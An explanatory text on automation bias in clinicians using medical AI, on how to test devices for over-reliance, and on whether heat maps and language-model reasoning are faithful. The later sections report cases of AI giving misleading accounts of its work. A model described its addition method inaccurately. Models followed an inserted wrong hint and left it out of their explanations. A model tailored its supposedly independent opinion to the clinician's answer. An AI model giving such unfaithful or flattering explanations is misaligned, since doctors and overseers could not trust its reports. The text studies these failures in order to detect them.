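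False flags did influence inexperienced readers of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (2025), nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, in 20 scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. For very experienced readers, it was 19 of 30 both with and without AI. A manufacturer therefore cannot assume that its users will dismiss false flags because some mammography readers did.

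### What doctors did with wrong language-model advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

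Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% on a scale covering their diagnoses, reasoning and next steps, while those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. The difference after statistical adjustment was 14 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 20. That average includes three cases where both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those cases, the wrong advice lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where it appeared, even though the doctors were free to ignore it. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants in each group consulted the model.

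This trial had no unaided group either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that included an unaided baseline. Wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below that baseline.

A real model might never make the errors that testers insert deliberately. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) used a model's own mistakes instead, in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw the model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers.

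In 48 of the 736 decisions, a physician who had answered correctly then saw a wrong answer from the model. Physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these 48 decisions (65%, interval 51% to 78%). They did so in 23 of the 25 decisions where they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

The researchers did not assign supportive citations at random, and questions with convincing citations may have been harder. Even so, a manufacturer that tests its users only on wrong answers with obviously irrelevant sources would greatly overestimate how often they catch errors. Whether explanations reduce over-reliance in general is a question for the tests of explanations themselves.

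### Better with AI, but sometimes worse than the AI alone

Clinicians can still do better overall with AI. In the dermatology study, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the model's answers, because they corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and changed only 23 correct ones to wrong ones. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial that 58 doctors completed. Those with access to a language model scored 71.4%, and those with only conventional resources scored 42.6%.

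But in that trial, the model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the doctors using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) had already seen something similar with GPT-4 in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), access to the model in that study did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well by itself. In a later trial of treatment decisions, physicians scored higher with GPT-4 than without it but took longer, and again did not clearly beat the model alone.

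One explanation is that the physicians did not know how to question the model. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) therefore built a version of GPT-4 that produced its own assessment of a case and then compared it with the clinician's. Seventy American clinicians took part. They averaged 85% when they saw the AI's assessment first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians with conventional resources. The AI alone scored 87% in the main analysis, which was not significantly different from either group that used it.

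Adding a competent doctor to a good model could make the result worse. The clinicians in the signal-detection example reject 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones. Suppose they always make the right decision after rejecting a wrong output and always make a wrong decision after rejecting a correct one.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | AI alone is right | Clinician with AI is right |
|---|---|---|
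| 20% | 80% | 84% |
| 14% (one in seven) | 86% | 86% |
| 2% | 98% | 89% |

The same clinicians make the final results more accurate when the model is poor and less accurate when it is good. Real clinicians would probably reject fewer outputs once they noticed that the model was usually right, but then they would also catch fewer of its errors. They can catch more errors and also reject fewer correct outputs only if d′, their ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones, is higher.

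This table also gives all mistakes equal weight, although some are more harmful than others. Nine unnecessary second looks at healthy lungs might be acceptable if they keep one patient from being sent home with a collapsed lung. A trial in which the AI alone has the best average score is therefore weak grounds for removing the clinician, but it does show that the clinician's presence cannot be assumed to add safety.

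### Designing the test

The participants should be the kind of clinicians who will use the device. Experience made a large difference in both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, so a manufacturer that tests only senior radiologists on a tool that junior doctors will use at night will overestimate how many errors the junior doctors catch. Twenty or thirty volunteers from one teaching hospital are easy to recruit but more likely than average to be interested in AI.

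The errors can come from the accuracy tests, which have already identified collapsed lungs that the device missed and healthy lungs that it flagged. These are better than invented errors because they are as subtle or as crude as the ones the device really makes. Selecting errors deliberately also saves a lot of work. Chanda and colleagues let errors occur naturally, and only 6.5% of the decisions in their study tested whether a physician would hold on to a correct answer despite wrong advice.

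Some of the missed cases will be impossible for anyone to see. The manufacturer should keep them in the set if it wants to know how often patients are harmed, but it can't use them to measure over-reliance, because doctors would miss them with or without the tool.

The test material should also resemble the real work. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) tested 20 residents on written descriptions of breast images. Written descriptions are cheap and easy to control, but a doctor who reasons well about a described shadow may still overlook the shadow on a screen. Checking the AI's output should take as much effort in the test as it does in practice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If emergency doctors have to open another program to compare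 an older X-ray, the test should require it.

A test that includes time pressure should specify how long clinicians have for each case. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians were told to put quality before quantity and spent more than ten minutes on each case. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, recorded an average of 21 seconds for a double reading of a mammogram without AI. The manufacturer of the collapsed-lung tool could time doctors during busy shifts in two or three emergency departments, then run the test at the same pace with a few interruptions.

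A study should show clinicians the AI's output at the same point in their work as the product does. If the device outlines suspicious areas as soon as the image opens, a study that has doctors give their own answer first tests a different workflow. Asking for an answer first does give cleaner data, because testers can see each change of mind. A manufacturer could run a small answer-first study to understand why doctors make mistakes, and a larger one with the real screen to decide whether the device passes.

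The test must compare doctors' work with and without the AI, because otherwise errors caused by over-reliance can't be told apart from errors on cases that are simply hard. Usually, each doctor reads every case twice, once with the AI and once without, several weeks apart so that they forget the images. Half the doctors should start with the AI and half without. If everyone starts unaided, as in the Nottingham study, the effects of practice, memory or a change in workload could be mistaken for an effect of the AI.

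Finally, the analysis has to allow for differences among clinicians and among cases. Everett and colleagues used a model that treated their clinicians as a sample from a larger population but their six cases as fixed. Their intervals therefore indicate how other clinicians might do on the same six cases, but not how they might do on different ones. A device study should treat both clinicians and cases as samples, which statisticians call a multi-reader, multi-case analysis. The collapsed-lung tool needs about 1,317 readings of missed cases in each condition. If the manufacturer gets them by showing the same five images to 264 doctors, it will learn little about how doctors do on other missed cases.

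### Why seeded errors make people more alert

The collapsed-lung tool misses 20 cases in 10,000 X-rays, or 0.2%. At that rate, a test would need about 658,500 readings to include 1,317 readings of missed cases. No manufacturer will run a test that large, so tests contain a much higher proportion of errors than real work does. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 12 of the 40 main suggestions were wrong. In the Nottingham study, 28 of the 60 were wrong, and in one arm of the Pakistani trial, half of the cases contained errors.

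People who keep meeting errors start to look for them. Signal detection theory can show how strong the effect might be. For someone who knows how common errors are, the threshold that gives the best results satisfies

d′ × c = ln(number of correct outputs per wrong one ÷ k)

where k is how many times worse it is to accept a wrong output than to reject a correct one. In the example with 500 outputs, there are four correct outputs for each wrong one, and the clinicians' threshold of 0.51 fits a k of about 1.8. Suppose they keep the same k and the same d′ but move to a ward where 2% of outputs are wrong. The best threshold rises to about 2.15, and at that point they would catch only 8% of the errors, instead of 60%.

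Real people do not adjust this precisely, and doctors would presumably treat a missed collapsed lung as much worse than k = 1.8 implies. Still, the clinicians in this calculation are as skilled as before and have only responded sensibly to a device that is nearly always right.

There is little direct evidence on rare AI errors, but there is some on rare disease. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took mammograms of 379 women with cancer and 379 without, all from routine Swedish screening, and had three radiologists read them again under test conditions, without telling them that half of the women had cancer. In the original screening, where cancer was rare, sensitivity was 61% and specificity 98%. In the test without AI, sensitivity was 81% and specificity 67%. The researchers think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and began to recall more women.

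This changed the frequency of cancer, not of AI errors. Unlike the test readers, the original radiologists also knew about symptoms and earlier biopsies, which may be why d′, calculated from these figures, fell from about 2.4 to 1.3. The test readers found more cancers mainly because their threshold was much lower. A manufacturer that relied on the 81% would have badly misjudged performance in routine screening.

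Tests may also underestimate how many errors clinicians catch at work, because volunteers may take less care when no patient will suffer if they miss a collapsed lung. Yet doctors accepted many errors even in experiments where errors were very common.

Manufacturers can spread the errors over several sessions and analyse separately the first error each doctor meets, when no earlier error has made the doctor suspicious. They can also give different groups different error rates, such as 5% and 20%. If the group with fewer errors catches a smaller share of them, the catch rate in practice is likely to be lower still, and an assessor should read the result as an upper limit. Using separate groups requires more doctors, and the 5% group needs four times as many readings as the 20% group for the same precision.

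### Remedies that researchers have tried

Sterz and colleagues recommend considering having clinicians make their own judgment before they see the device's output, because a number or diagnosis on the screen makes people notice whatever fits it. Everett and colleagues compared this order with showing the AI output first in a trial and found no significant difference in overall scores. Clinicians who saw the AI output first did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

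That result does not show whether judging first protects patients from the model's errors, because the researchers did not insert any. When a model is usually right, the order that leads clinicians to agree with it more often will tend to perform better. The researchers also saw signs that the model was adapting its "independent" opinion to the answer the clinician had just typed in, despite instructions not to. A clinician's wrong first impression could then be repeated as a second opinion. All the physicians in the dermatology study judged first, and they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that the model contradicted.

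The evidence for showing uncertainty is more encouraging. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was averaged from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (interval 1.4 to 13.9).

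The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so either could be responsible for the result. The light is a second AI system that checks the first. It will help when the checking models detect the error, but if they all make the same error, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A manufacturer that adopts this remedy should include some of these shared errors in its tests.

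Training is the easiest remedy for hospitals to buy, but the trials provide little evidence that it works. The 20-hour course did not stop the Pakistani doctors from following bad advice, but every participant had taken it, so the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. Practice with real errors seems more promising than lectures. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who encountered system failures during training became better at recognising them later. This supports the forced-error mode that Spain's AI agency recommends, although studies would still need to test whether the benefit lasts for months.

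A second reader helps most if that person has not seen the AI's output. If two clinicians each catch 60% of errors independently, together they catch 84%. The false alarm rate also rises, from 10% for one clinician to 19% for both, and somebody has to resolve their disagreements.

Two readers who look at the same AI output are not independent. In the Swedish study, two radiologists read every image and discussed any that either had flagged. When both used AI, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without it, and found 16 that they had missed without it. The AI made them better overall at telling cancer from healthy tissue, since specificity rose from 67% to 86% and d′ from about 1.3 to 1.8, but double reading did not prevent the new misses. For the collapsed-lung tool, the safest form of double reading would be to have a second doctor read unflagged images without knowing that the tool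 had processed them, but this would take up much of the time that the tool was supposed to save the hospital.

### Why a duty of "awareness" is hard to enforce

Laux and Ruschemeier favour the broader reading of Article 14, under which a printed warning about automation bias is not enough unless it works. But they expect this reading to be hard to enforce. An authority would have to show that overseers' decisions were biased, and one bad decision is weak evidence of bias, because a doctor can miss a collapsed lung for many reasons. Re-creating the work as an experiment after an accident would be slow and expensive, and sometimes nobody knows what the correct decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that courts will have to rely mainly on experts, who could examine the information that overseers received or look for signs of inattention in the timing of their decisions.

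Even a good study of the collapsed-lung tool can prove little about one patient. Of the 20 collapses that the tool misses each year, doctors would find 14 working alone, but they find 10 when using the tool. They would have overlooked six of the ten patients they now miss anyway. If a lawyer asks whether over-reliance caused one patient's injury, the study therefore supports a probability of about 40%. The same figures are good evidence that the device, as designed, causes about four missed diagnoses a year. An authority would therefore do better to ask for the study before sale than to look for over-reliance after an accident.

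Article 14 mentions automation bias only in the manufacturer's duties, although the hospital controls many of the causes of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that hospitals should share the duty for the causes they control, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training and support.

Laux and Ruschemeier also warn that the Act could lead manufacturers to design devices that make doctors distrust them, because it mentions over-reliance but not the opposite bias. A maximum false-alarm rate in the acceptance criterion would prevent this. They want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on automation bias, which would at least give assessors a reason to ask for hit rates and false-alarm rates instead of a signed training record.

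## Testing whether explanations are faithful and useful

If doctors miss too many of a device's errors in a seeded-error test, the manufacturer may add an explanation of why the device flagged an image, hoping that doctors will notice when the reason is bad. This works only if the explanation is faithful to the model, doctors understand it, and it improves their decisions, and each of these conditions needs a separate test.

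Suppose the collapsed-lung tool flags an X-ray because the image contains a chest drain, and its heat map highlights the drain. The map is faithful, but a doctor may mistake the bright patch for trapped air. Another doctor may understand the map and still accept the flag because the queue is long. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A program that drew a bright band around the edge of both lungs on every image would reveal nothing about the model, but it might remind junior doctors where to look.

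### The main kinds of explanation

| Kind | What a clinician might see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | Colour over the parts of an X-ray that most affected the output | What the model found there |
| Feature scores | "Breathing rate +11 points, blood pressure +8 points" | Whether the two matter mainly in combination |
| Similar cases | Three past X-rays that the model represents in a similar way, with their diagnoses | In what respect the model treats them as similar |
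| Counterfactual | "No alert if the breathing rate had been below 22" | Which other changes would also have prevented the alert |
| Model simple enough to read | A points table that a nurse can add up | Whether the points are medically sensible |
| Written reason | A paragraph arguing for a diagnosis | Whether the model used any of it |

Most research concerns heat maps and feature scores. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of these, 37 used heat maps, feature scores or similar methods, and 11 used examples such as similar cases or counterfactuals.

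The most common heat-map method, Grad-CAM, appeared in 20 of the studies. An image model's later layers hold a coarse grid of detected patterns. Grad-CAM calculates how much a small increase in each pattern would raise the score for a collapsed lung, then colours the grid squares where the influential patterns occur. Stretching this grid over the X-ray blurs the map's edges.

SHAP, a common method for feature scores, divides a prediction among its inputs with a formula from game theory. Suppose the deterioration predictor starts from a 5% risk for an average patient. This patient's breathing rate alone would raise the risk to 12%, the blood pressure alone to 9%, and both together to 24%. The breathing rate adds 7 points if it comes first (12 − 5) and 15 if it comes second (24 − 9), so its score is the average, 11. The blood pressure scores 8, the average of 4 and 12. The two scores add up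 to the full 19-point rise, but they don't show that 8 of those points arise only because the two signs occur together.

### Randomising the model's weights

A model's weights are the internal numbers that training adjusts. If an explanation describes what the model learned, destroying those numbers should change it. Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this idea into a test for heat maps:

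1. Produce heat maps for a set of images with the trained model.
2. Replace the weights in the last layer with random numbers and produce the maps again.
3. Randomise the layer before it, and continue until nothing that the model learned remains.
4. Compare each new map with the original, for example by ranking the pixels by importance in both and correlating the ranks.

The logic is easiest to see in a small model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The two weights are a simple explanation of its output because they give its sensitivity to each input, so changing the weights changes the explanation. A related test trains a second model on the same images with shuffled diagnoses and checks that its explanation maps differ from the original model's.

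According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed faithfulness tests because their maps did not depend on the model's weights or training data. A map that mostly traces edges can look convincing without depending on the model. On an X-ray, it would outline the ribs and lungs neatly even for a model that had learned nothing.

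Newer designs can pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image classifier with built-in maps, which changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights.

The test is limited because its results depend on the images and the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated it with images of two objects, only one of which determined the correct label, and guided backpropagation passed. A manufacturer should therefore run the test on its own model and X-rays rather than rely on a method's reputation. Passing also doesn't show that a map is correct, since a map can change with the model and still highlight the wrong place.

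The two-object images suggest a more demanding test, because the testers knew where a correct map had to point. The manufacturer of the collapsed-lung tool could train a copy of its model on images in which every collapsed lung appears with a small marker. After confirming that the copy relies on the marker, testers would check whether the heat maps highlight it. If the maps miss the marker, they are unlikely to reveal reliance on a chest drain either.

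### Deleting the regions marked important

If the model relied on the regions that a heat map marks, blanking them out should change the output. Testers blank out the 5% of pixels that the map ranks as most important, run the model again, and repeat with 10%, 20% and so on. For comparison, they also blank out the same number of randomly chosen pixels. Suppose the tool's score for a collapsed lung is 0.92. If the score falls to 0.35 when testers blank out the top-ranked 10% of pixels, but only to 0.88 when they blank out a random 10%, the map has marked something the model uses.

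*Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports a reverse version on chest X-rays, in which the researchers kept the marked regions and measured how much of the model's prediction score survived. They summarised each method's results as an area under a curve, where higher is better. Guided integrated gradients, one of the newer methods, scored 0.735, compared with 0.683 for a random mask and 0.594 for Grad-CAM. The regions that Grad-CAM marked therefore preserved less of the prediction score than random ones.

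The researchers advise caution with this measure because it contradicted their visual impression that Grad-CAM gave more focused maps. That is a weak reason to doubt it, since people may simply like focused maps. A better reason is that an X-ray with large parts missing looks unlike anything in the training data, so the model may respond to the damage itself. Scattered random pixels may also preserve the outline of the chest better than one solid patch.

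Replacing a region with realistic content avoids some of this. For example, an engineer could digitally remove a drain and fill the gap with plausible lung. For the deterioration predictor, an engineer could replace a high breathing rate with a normal one, but a normal breathing rate beside a very low oxygen level may be as unrealistic as a blank patch.

### Repeating the explanation with slightly changed inputs

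In a stability test, engineers make small changes to an X-ray that should not matter, such as brightening it or shifting it by a few pixels. They keep the cases in which the model's output stays about the same and compare the explanations before and after the change. If the heat map moves from the left lung to the right while the score stays at 0.92, a doctor has little reason to rely on either map.

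A stable explanation isn't necessarily faithful. The program that always draws a band around the lungs would get a perfect stability score, because its map never depends on the model. A faithful explanation may also change if the small change in the image made the model rely on something else. Testers can check this by running the deletion test on both versions of the image.

### Overlap with an expert's marking

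Another common test compares the heat map with an area a radiologist has outlined. The usual measure is intersection over union, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If the map marks 400 pixels, the radiologist marks 300 and they share 200, the total is 400 + 300 − 200 = 500, and the score is 200 ÷ 500 = 0.4. A heat map has no sharp edge, so the manufacturer should decide before the test how bright a pixel must be to count, since a different cut-off could change the result considerably.

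Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared seven heat-map methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* reports that Grad-CAM did best, but the maps from all seven methods differed significantly from the human benchmark. It also describes a study in which Arun and colleagues tested eight methods, including on collapsed lungs, and concluded that heat maps need additional scrutiny before use in medical imaging.

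Newer methods do better on particular measures. Guided integrated gradients beat the random mask in the retention test, and the classifier with built-in maps passed the randomisation test. Ud Din and colleagues contrast two studies of explanations for prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps poorly, mainly because the maps pointed to the wrong places. In the other, seven radiologists found explanations based on medical concepts helpful. None of these studies repeated Saporta's comparison, so they do not show that the gap with radiologists has closed.

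Even perfect overlap with a radiologist's outline would not prove that an explanation is faithful, because the radiologist marks the disease, while a faithful map marks what the model used. If a model relies on a chest drain that lies across a collapsed lung, its map could overlap well with the outline. If the drain lies elsewhere, a faithful map will score badly because it shows the model's reliance on the drain. Choosing the explanation method with the highest overlap could therefore hide the model's faults. Overlap is more useful for checking a device that claims to locate disease, because the location is part of its output.

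### Whether clinicians understand the explanation

Researchers often test understanding by asking clinicians how clear an explanation is. Of the 33 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review that measured understanding explicitly, 25 reported a positive effect, often based on such ratings. But these ratings can be misleading. In one of the reviewed studies, 27 ophthalmologists assessed six kinds of output and often overestimated how well they understood them.

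More detailed explanations can hinder clinicians. In another study, 28 clinicians judged breast cancer cases with increasing amounts of explanation, from a confidence score to a detailed map of the tumour's location. The extra detail reduced their understanding and diagnostic accuracy, and had no significant effect on their trust.

Testers can learn more by giving users tasks with right and wrong answers. They could show doctors a heat map that covers a drain and ask what the tool reacted to, or show them two X-rays with their maps and ask which flag is more likely to be false. For the deterioration predictor, they could ask a nurse whether "breathing rate +11 points" means that treating the breathing would lower the patient's risk. The correct answer is no, because the points describe the model's calculation, not the cause of the illness.

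### Whether explanations help clinicians reject bad predictions

In the best-known trial on this question, heat maps did little to protect clinicians from a biased model. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes. Each clinician judged two cases without AI and six with it, three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps.

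Without AI, their accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

When clinicians used the biased model, heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of accuracy, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. But even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

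The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that researchers trained to predict age but presented as a predictor of pneumonia. Its heat map highlighted the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae of a patient who did not have pneumonia. This explanation should have been easy to reject, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. The map appears to have been reasonably faithful, so the failure lay in how clinicians used it.

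Later research qualifies this result but does not overturn it. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI predictions alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations, conventionally a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.29). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The averages do not show whether the gain came from rejecting wrong predictions or from accepting more of the correct ones.

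Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions with explanations, but only six explicitly tested the effect on safety, for example by including wrong outputs. Of those six, two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the more reliable studies, 35 neurosurgeons scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong. When 45 emergency physicians used a tool with heat maps on real patients, they did not change their diagnoses.

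The same review cites the largest experiment of this kind that its authors found, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions. The explanations did not reduce over-reliance on wrong suggestions, even though researchers had drawn them by hand, which rules out poor heat-map software as the cause. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look more at the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe, and nothing on the screen indicated that they should check it. This may explain why the explanations did not help.

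Some results are more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a study in which clinicians received both correct and incorrect recommendations, and explanations improved their overall performance. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, participants' confidence fell more after a wrong prediction when they could see an explanation (by 0.154, compared with 0.056 without one), although the standard errors were large. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* found that explanations of wrong predictions sometimes led people without medical training to correct their own mistakes.

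Explanations that make clinicians compare alternatives look more promising than heat maps. One team showed ten clinicians evidence both for and against a diagnosis. Another showed 16 readers similar past cases, which raised their accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. Both teams reported less over-reliance or better-judged trust. Ud Din and colleagues suggest that such explanations work because clinicians have to weigh the options themselves. Their suggestion is plausible, but the studies are far too small to support a claim about a particular device.

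A manufacturer should compare how users perform with the flag alone and with the flag plus its explanation, using both correct outputs and deliberately inserted errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, a limitation stated in the paper. When all the advice is correct, any explanation that makes people agree with it more often will appear to help.

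Adding a group that sees faulty explanations would make the comparison more informative. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (2026) describes one way to create them. The researchers shuffled the features and their contributions, and experts removed combinations that might be medically plausible. Clinicians then used these explanations in ten cases without knowing they were faulty. If clinicians perform equally well with real and shuffled explanations, any benefit probably comes from pausing to read something.

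None of this helps with the collapsed lungs that the tool misses, because an image without a flag has no heat map to examine.

### Why a fluent reason may not show how an answer arose

A language model writes its explanation the same way it writes its answer, by repeatedly choosing a likely next piece of text. If the explanation comes first, the answer may partly depend on it, but an explanation written afterwards cannot have produced the answer. Either way, the explanation is not guaranteed to describe how the model computed its answer.

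*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an unfaithful explanation. Researchers examining the inside of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that it added 36 and 59 partly with something like a table of remembered sums. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one. Barez and colleagues say a faithful explanation must include the factors that mattered and correctly describe how they led to the answer, though it need not cover every internal step. They also found that, of 35 recent medical AI papers that used step-by-step reasons, 14 relied on them as a real account of how the model worked.

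Testers can check a model's written reason without seeing inside the model by removing a detail the reason mentions and asking the question again. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 medical exam questions. Each model listed its reasoning steps and the words in the question that supported each one. When the researchers blanked out those words, one step at a time, the answer changed for only about 10% of the steps.

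*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi, 2026) ran a similar test on six other models and 150 questions. Of the medical concepts that the models cited, only 23.3% affected the answer when removed from the question. The share was 21% for correct answers and 40% for incorrect ones. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but on average shared only 9% of the cited concepts.

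These low figures probably overstate the problem. If a patient has fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung, a model may still diagnose pneumonia after testers delete the cough, even if it originally used all three findings. This could also explain why correct answers scored lower, since easy cases tend to contain more evidence than necessary. Removing findings in pairs would help to distinguish findings the model ignored from those it used but didn't need. Random variation can raise the figures, because some models changed their answers when the question stayed the same. Testers should measure that variation and subtract it.

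Removing steps slightly lowered overall accuracy for all three models. Afolabi and colleagues also report that it improved answers more often than it harmed them, but this is misleading because they compare the share of wrong answers that became right with the share of right answers that became wrong. ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to begin with.

In their other experiment, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers added a line to each question that named a wrong option as the correct answer. The models chose that option in 74% to 85% of cases, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. The hint almost never appeared in ChatGPT's and Gemini's explanations, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and a model might reasonably treat such a line as an instruction. Even so, a doctor who read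 an explanation that omitted the hint would not have learned what had changed the answer.

A patient's record can contain the same kind of hint. If an earlier doctor wrote "probable heart failure" and was wrong, a language model might copy the diagnosis and then justify it by citing the symptoms. The doctor reading the model's answer would see what looked like an independent second opinion. A manufacturer can test for this by adding wrong earlier diagnoses to test records, then counting how often the model repeats them and how often its explanation mentions them.

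*Position, Not Provenance* (2026) describes an experiment on models that read images. It added a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image to questions about chest X-rays. The text cues altered the models' explanations more than the image cues did. The paper proposes changing a medically important detail in a model's reasoning, feeding the edited reasoning back to the model and checking whether the answer changes. A change could mean that the answer depends on the reasoning, or just that the model defers to any text it receives, so the test needs a comparison that separates the two.

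All these tests examine only the model's inputs and outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls faithfulness the clearest gap in the field and found no clinical work that compared a model's written reasons with its internal processing.

Citations raise the same issue. A doctor can usefully check that an article exists and supports the statement beside it, but the model may have produced the diagnosis first and found the article afterwards. To test whether the source mattered, an engineer can remove it from the material the model searches, or reverse its conclusion, and see whether the answer changes. Doctors are likely to infer more from a citation than support for the statement beside it. In the dermatology study described earlier, physicians who thought a citation supported the model's wrong answer usually gave up their own correct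 one.

Written reasons may still improve decisions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each, either without AI or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*). Those who saw step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2).

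The researchers conclude that the reasons helped radiologists spot the model's errors, but their results support this only weakly. Asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasons also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so the radiologists who saw those reasons received better advice. Step-by-step reasons kept their advantage over the plain output in an analysis that adjusted for this, but the advantage was not statistically significant among cases where all three kinds of output were equally right or wrong. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it in 30% of cases with step-by-step reasons and in 25% to 31% with the plain output. When GPT-4 listed five possible diagnoses, radiologists followed a wrong first suggestion in 63% to 80% of cases.

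A persuasive explanation can also lead readers to accept a wrong suggestion. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a 2026 study by Song and colleagues in which ten readers judged 100 chest imaging cases with help from language models. Better explanations made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but they also multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong one by 1.71. If readers would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions, they would then accept about 63%. In one case, the model wrongly suggested a type of cancer and gave an explanation that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the suggestion.

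Some designs make written explanations easier to verify. UpDoc's insulin doses come from a fixed algorithm, so a tester can check whether any explanation of a dose is correct by comparing it with the algorithm's inputs and rules.

### Whether medical AI needs explanations at all

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that thorough validation protects patients better than explanations of individual outputs. A heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output but not which feature there mattered, so the doctor has to guess, often in the model's favor. Doctors also accept many treatments without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they are effective.

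Later trials mostly support this view for heat maps, since few show that the maps help doctors reject wrong outputs. But validation protects only the patients it covers, as the earlier study of X-rays with and without chest drains showed. That study, also led by Oakden-Rayner, is a good argument for more detailed validation. It supports explanations less, because the radiologist who reviewed the errors did not need a heat map to find the problem.

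Clinicians also need information to decide whether to trust an output. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2026) suggests telling them about the system's intended use, limits, uncertainty and evidence. A note that the tool misses half of small lung collapses on images of patients lying down may be more useful than a heat map, and testers can check whether it is true.

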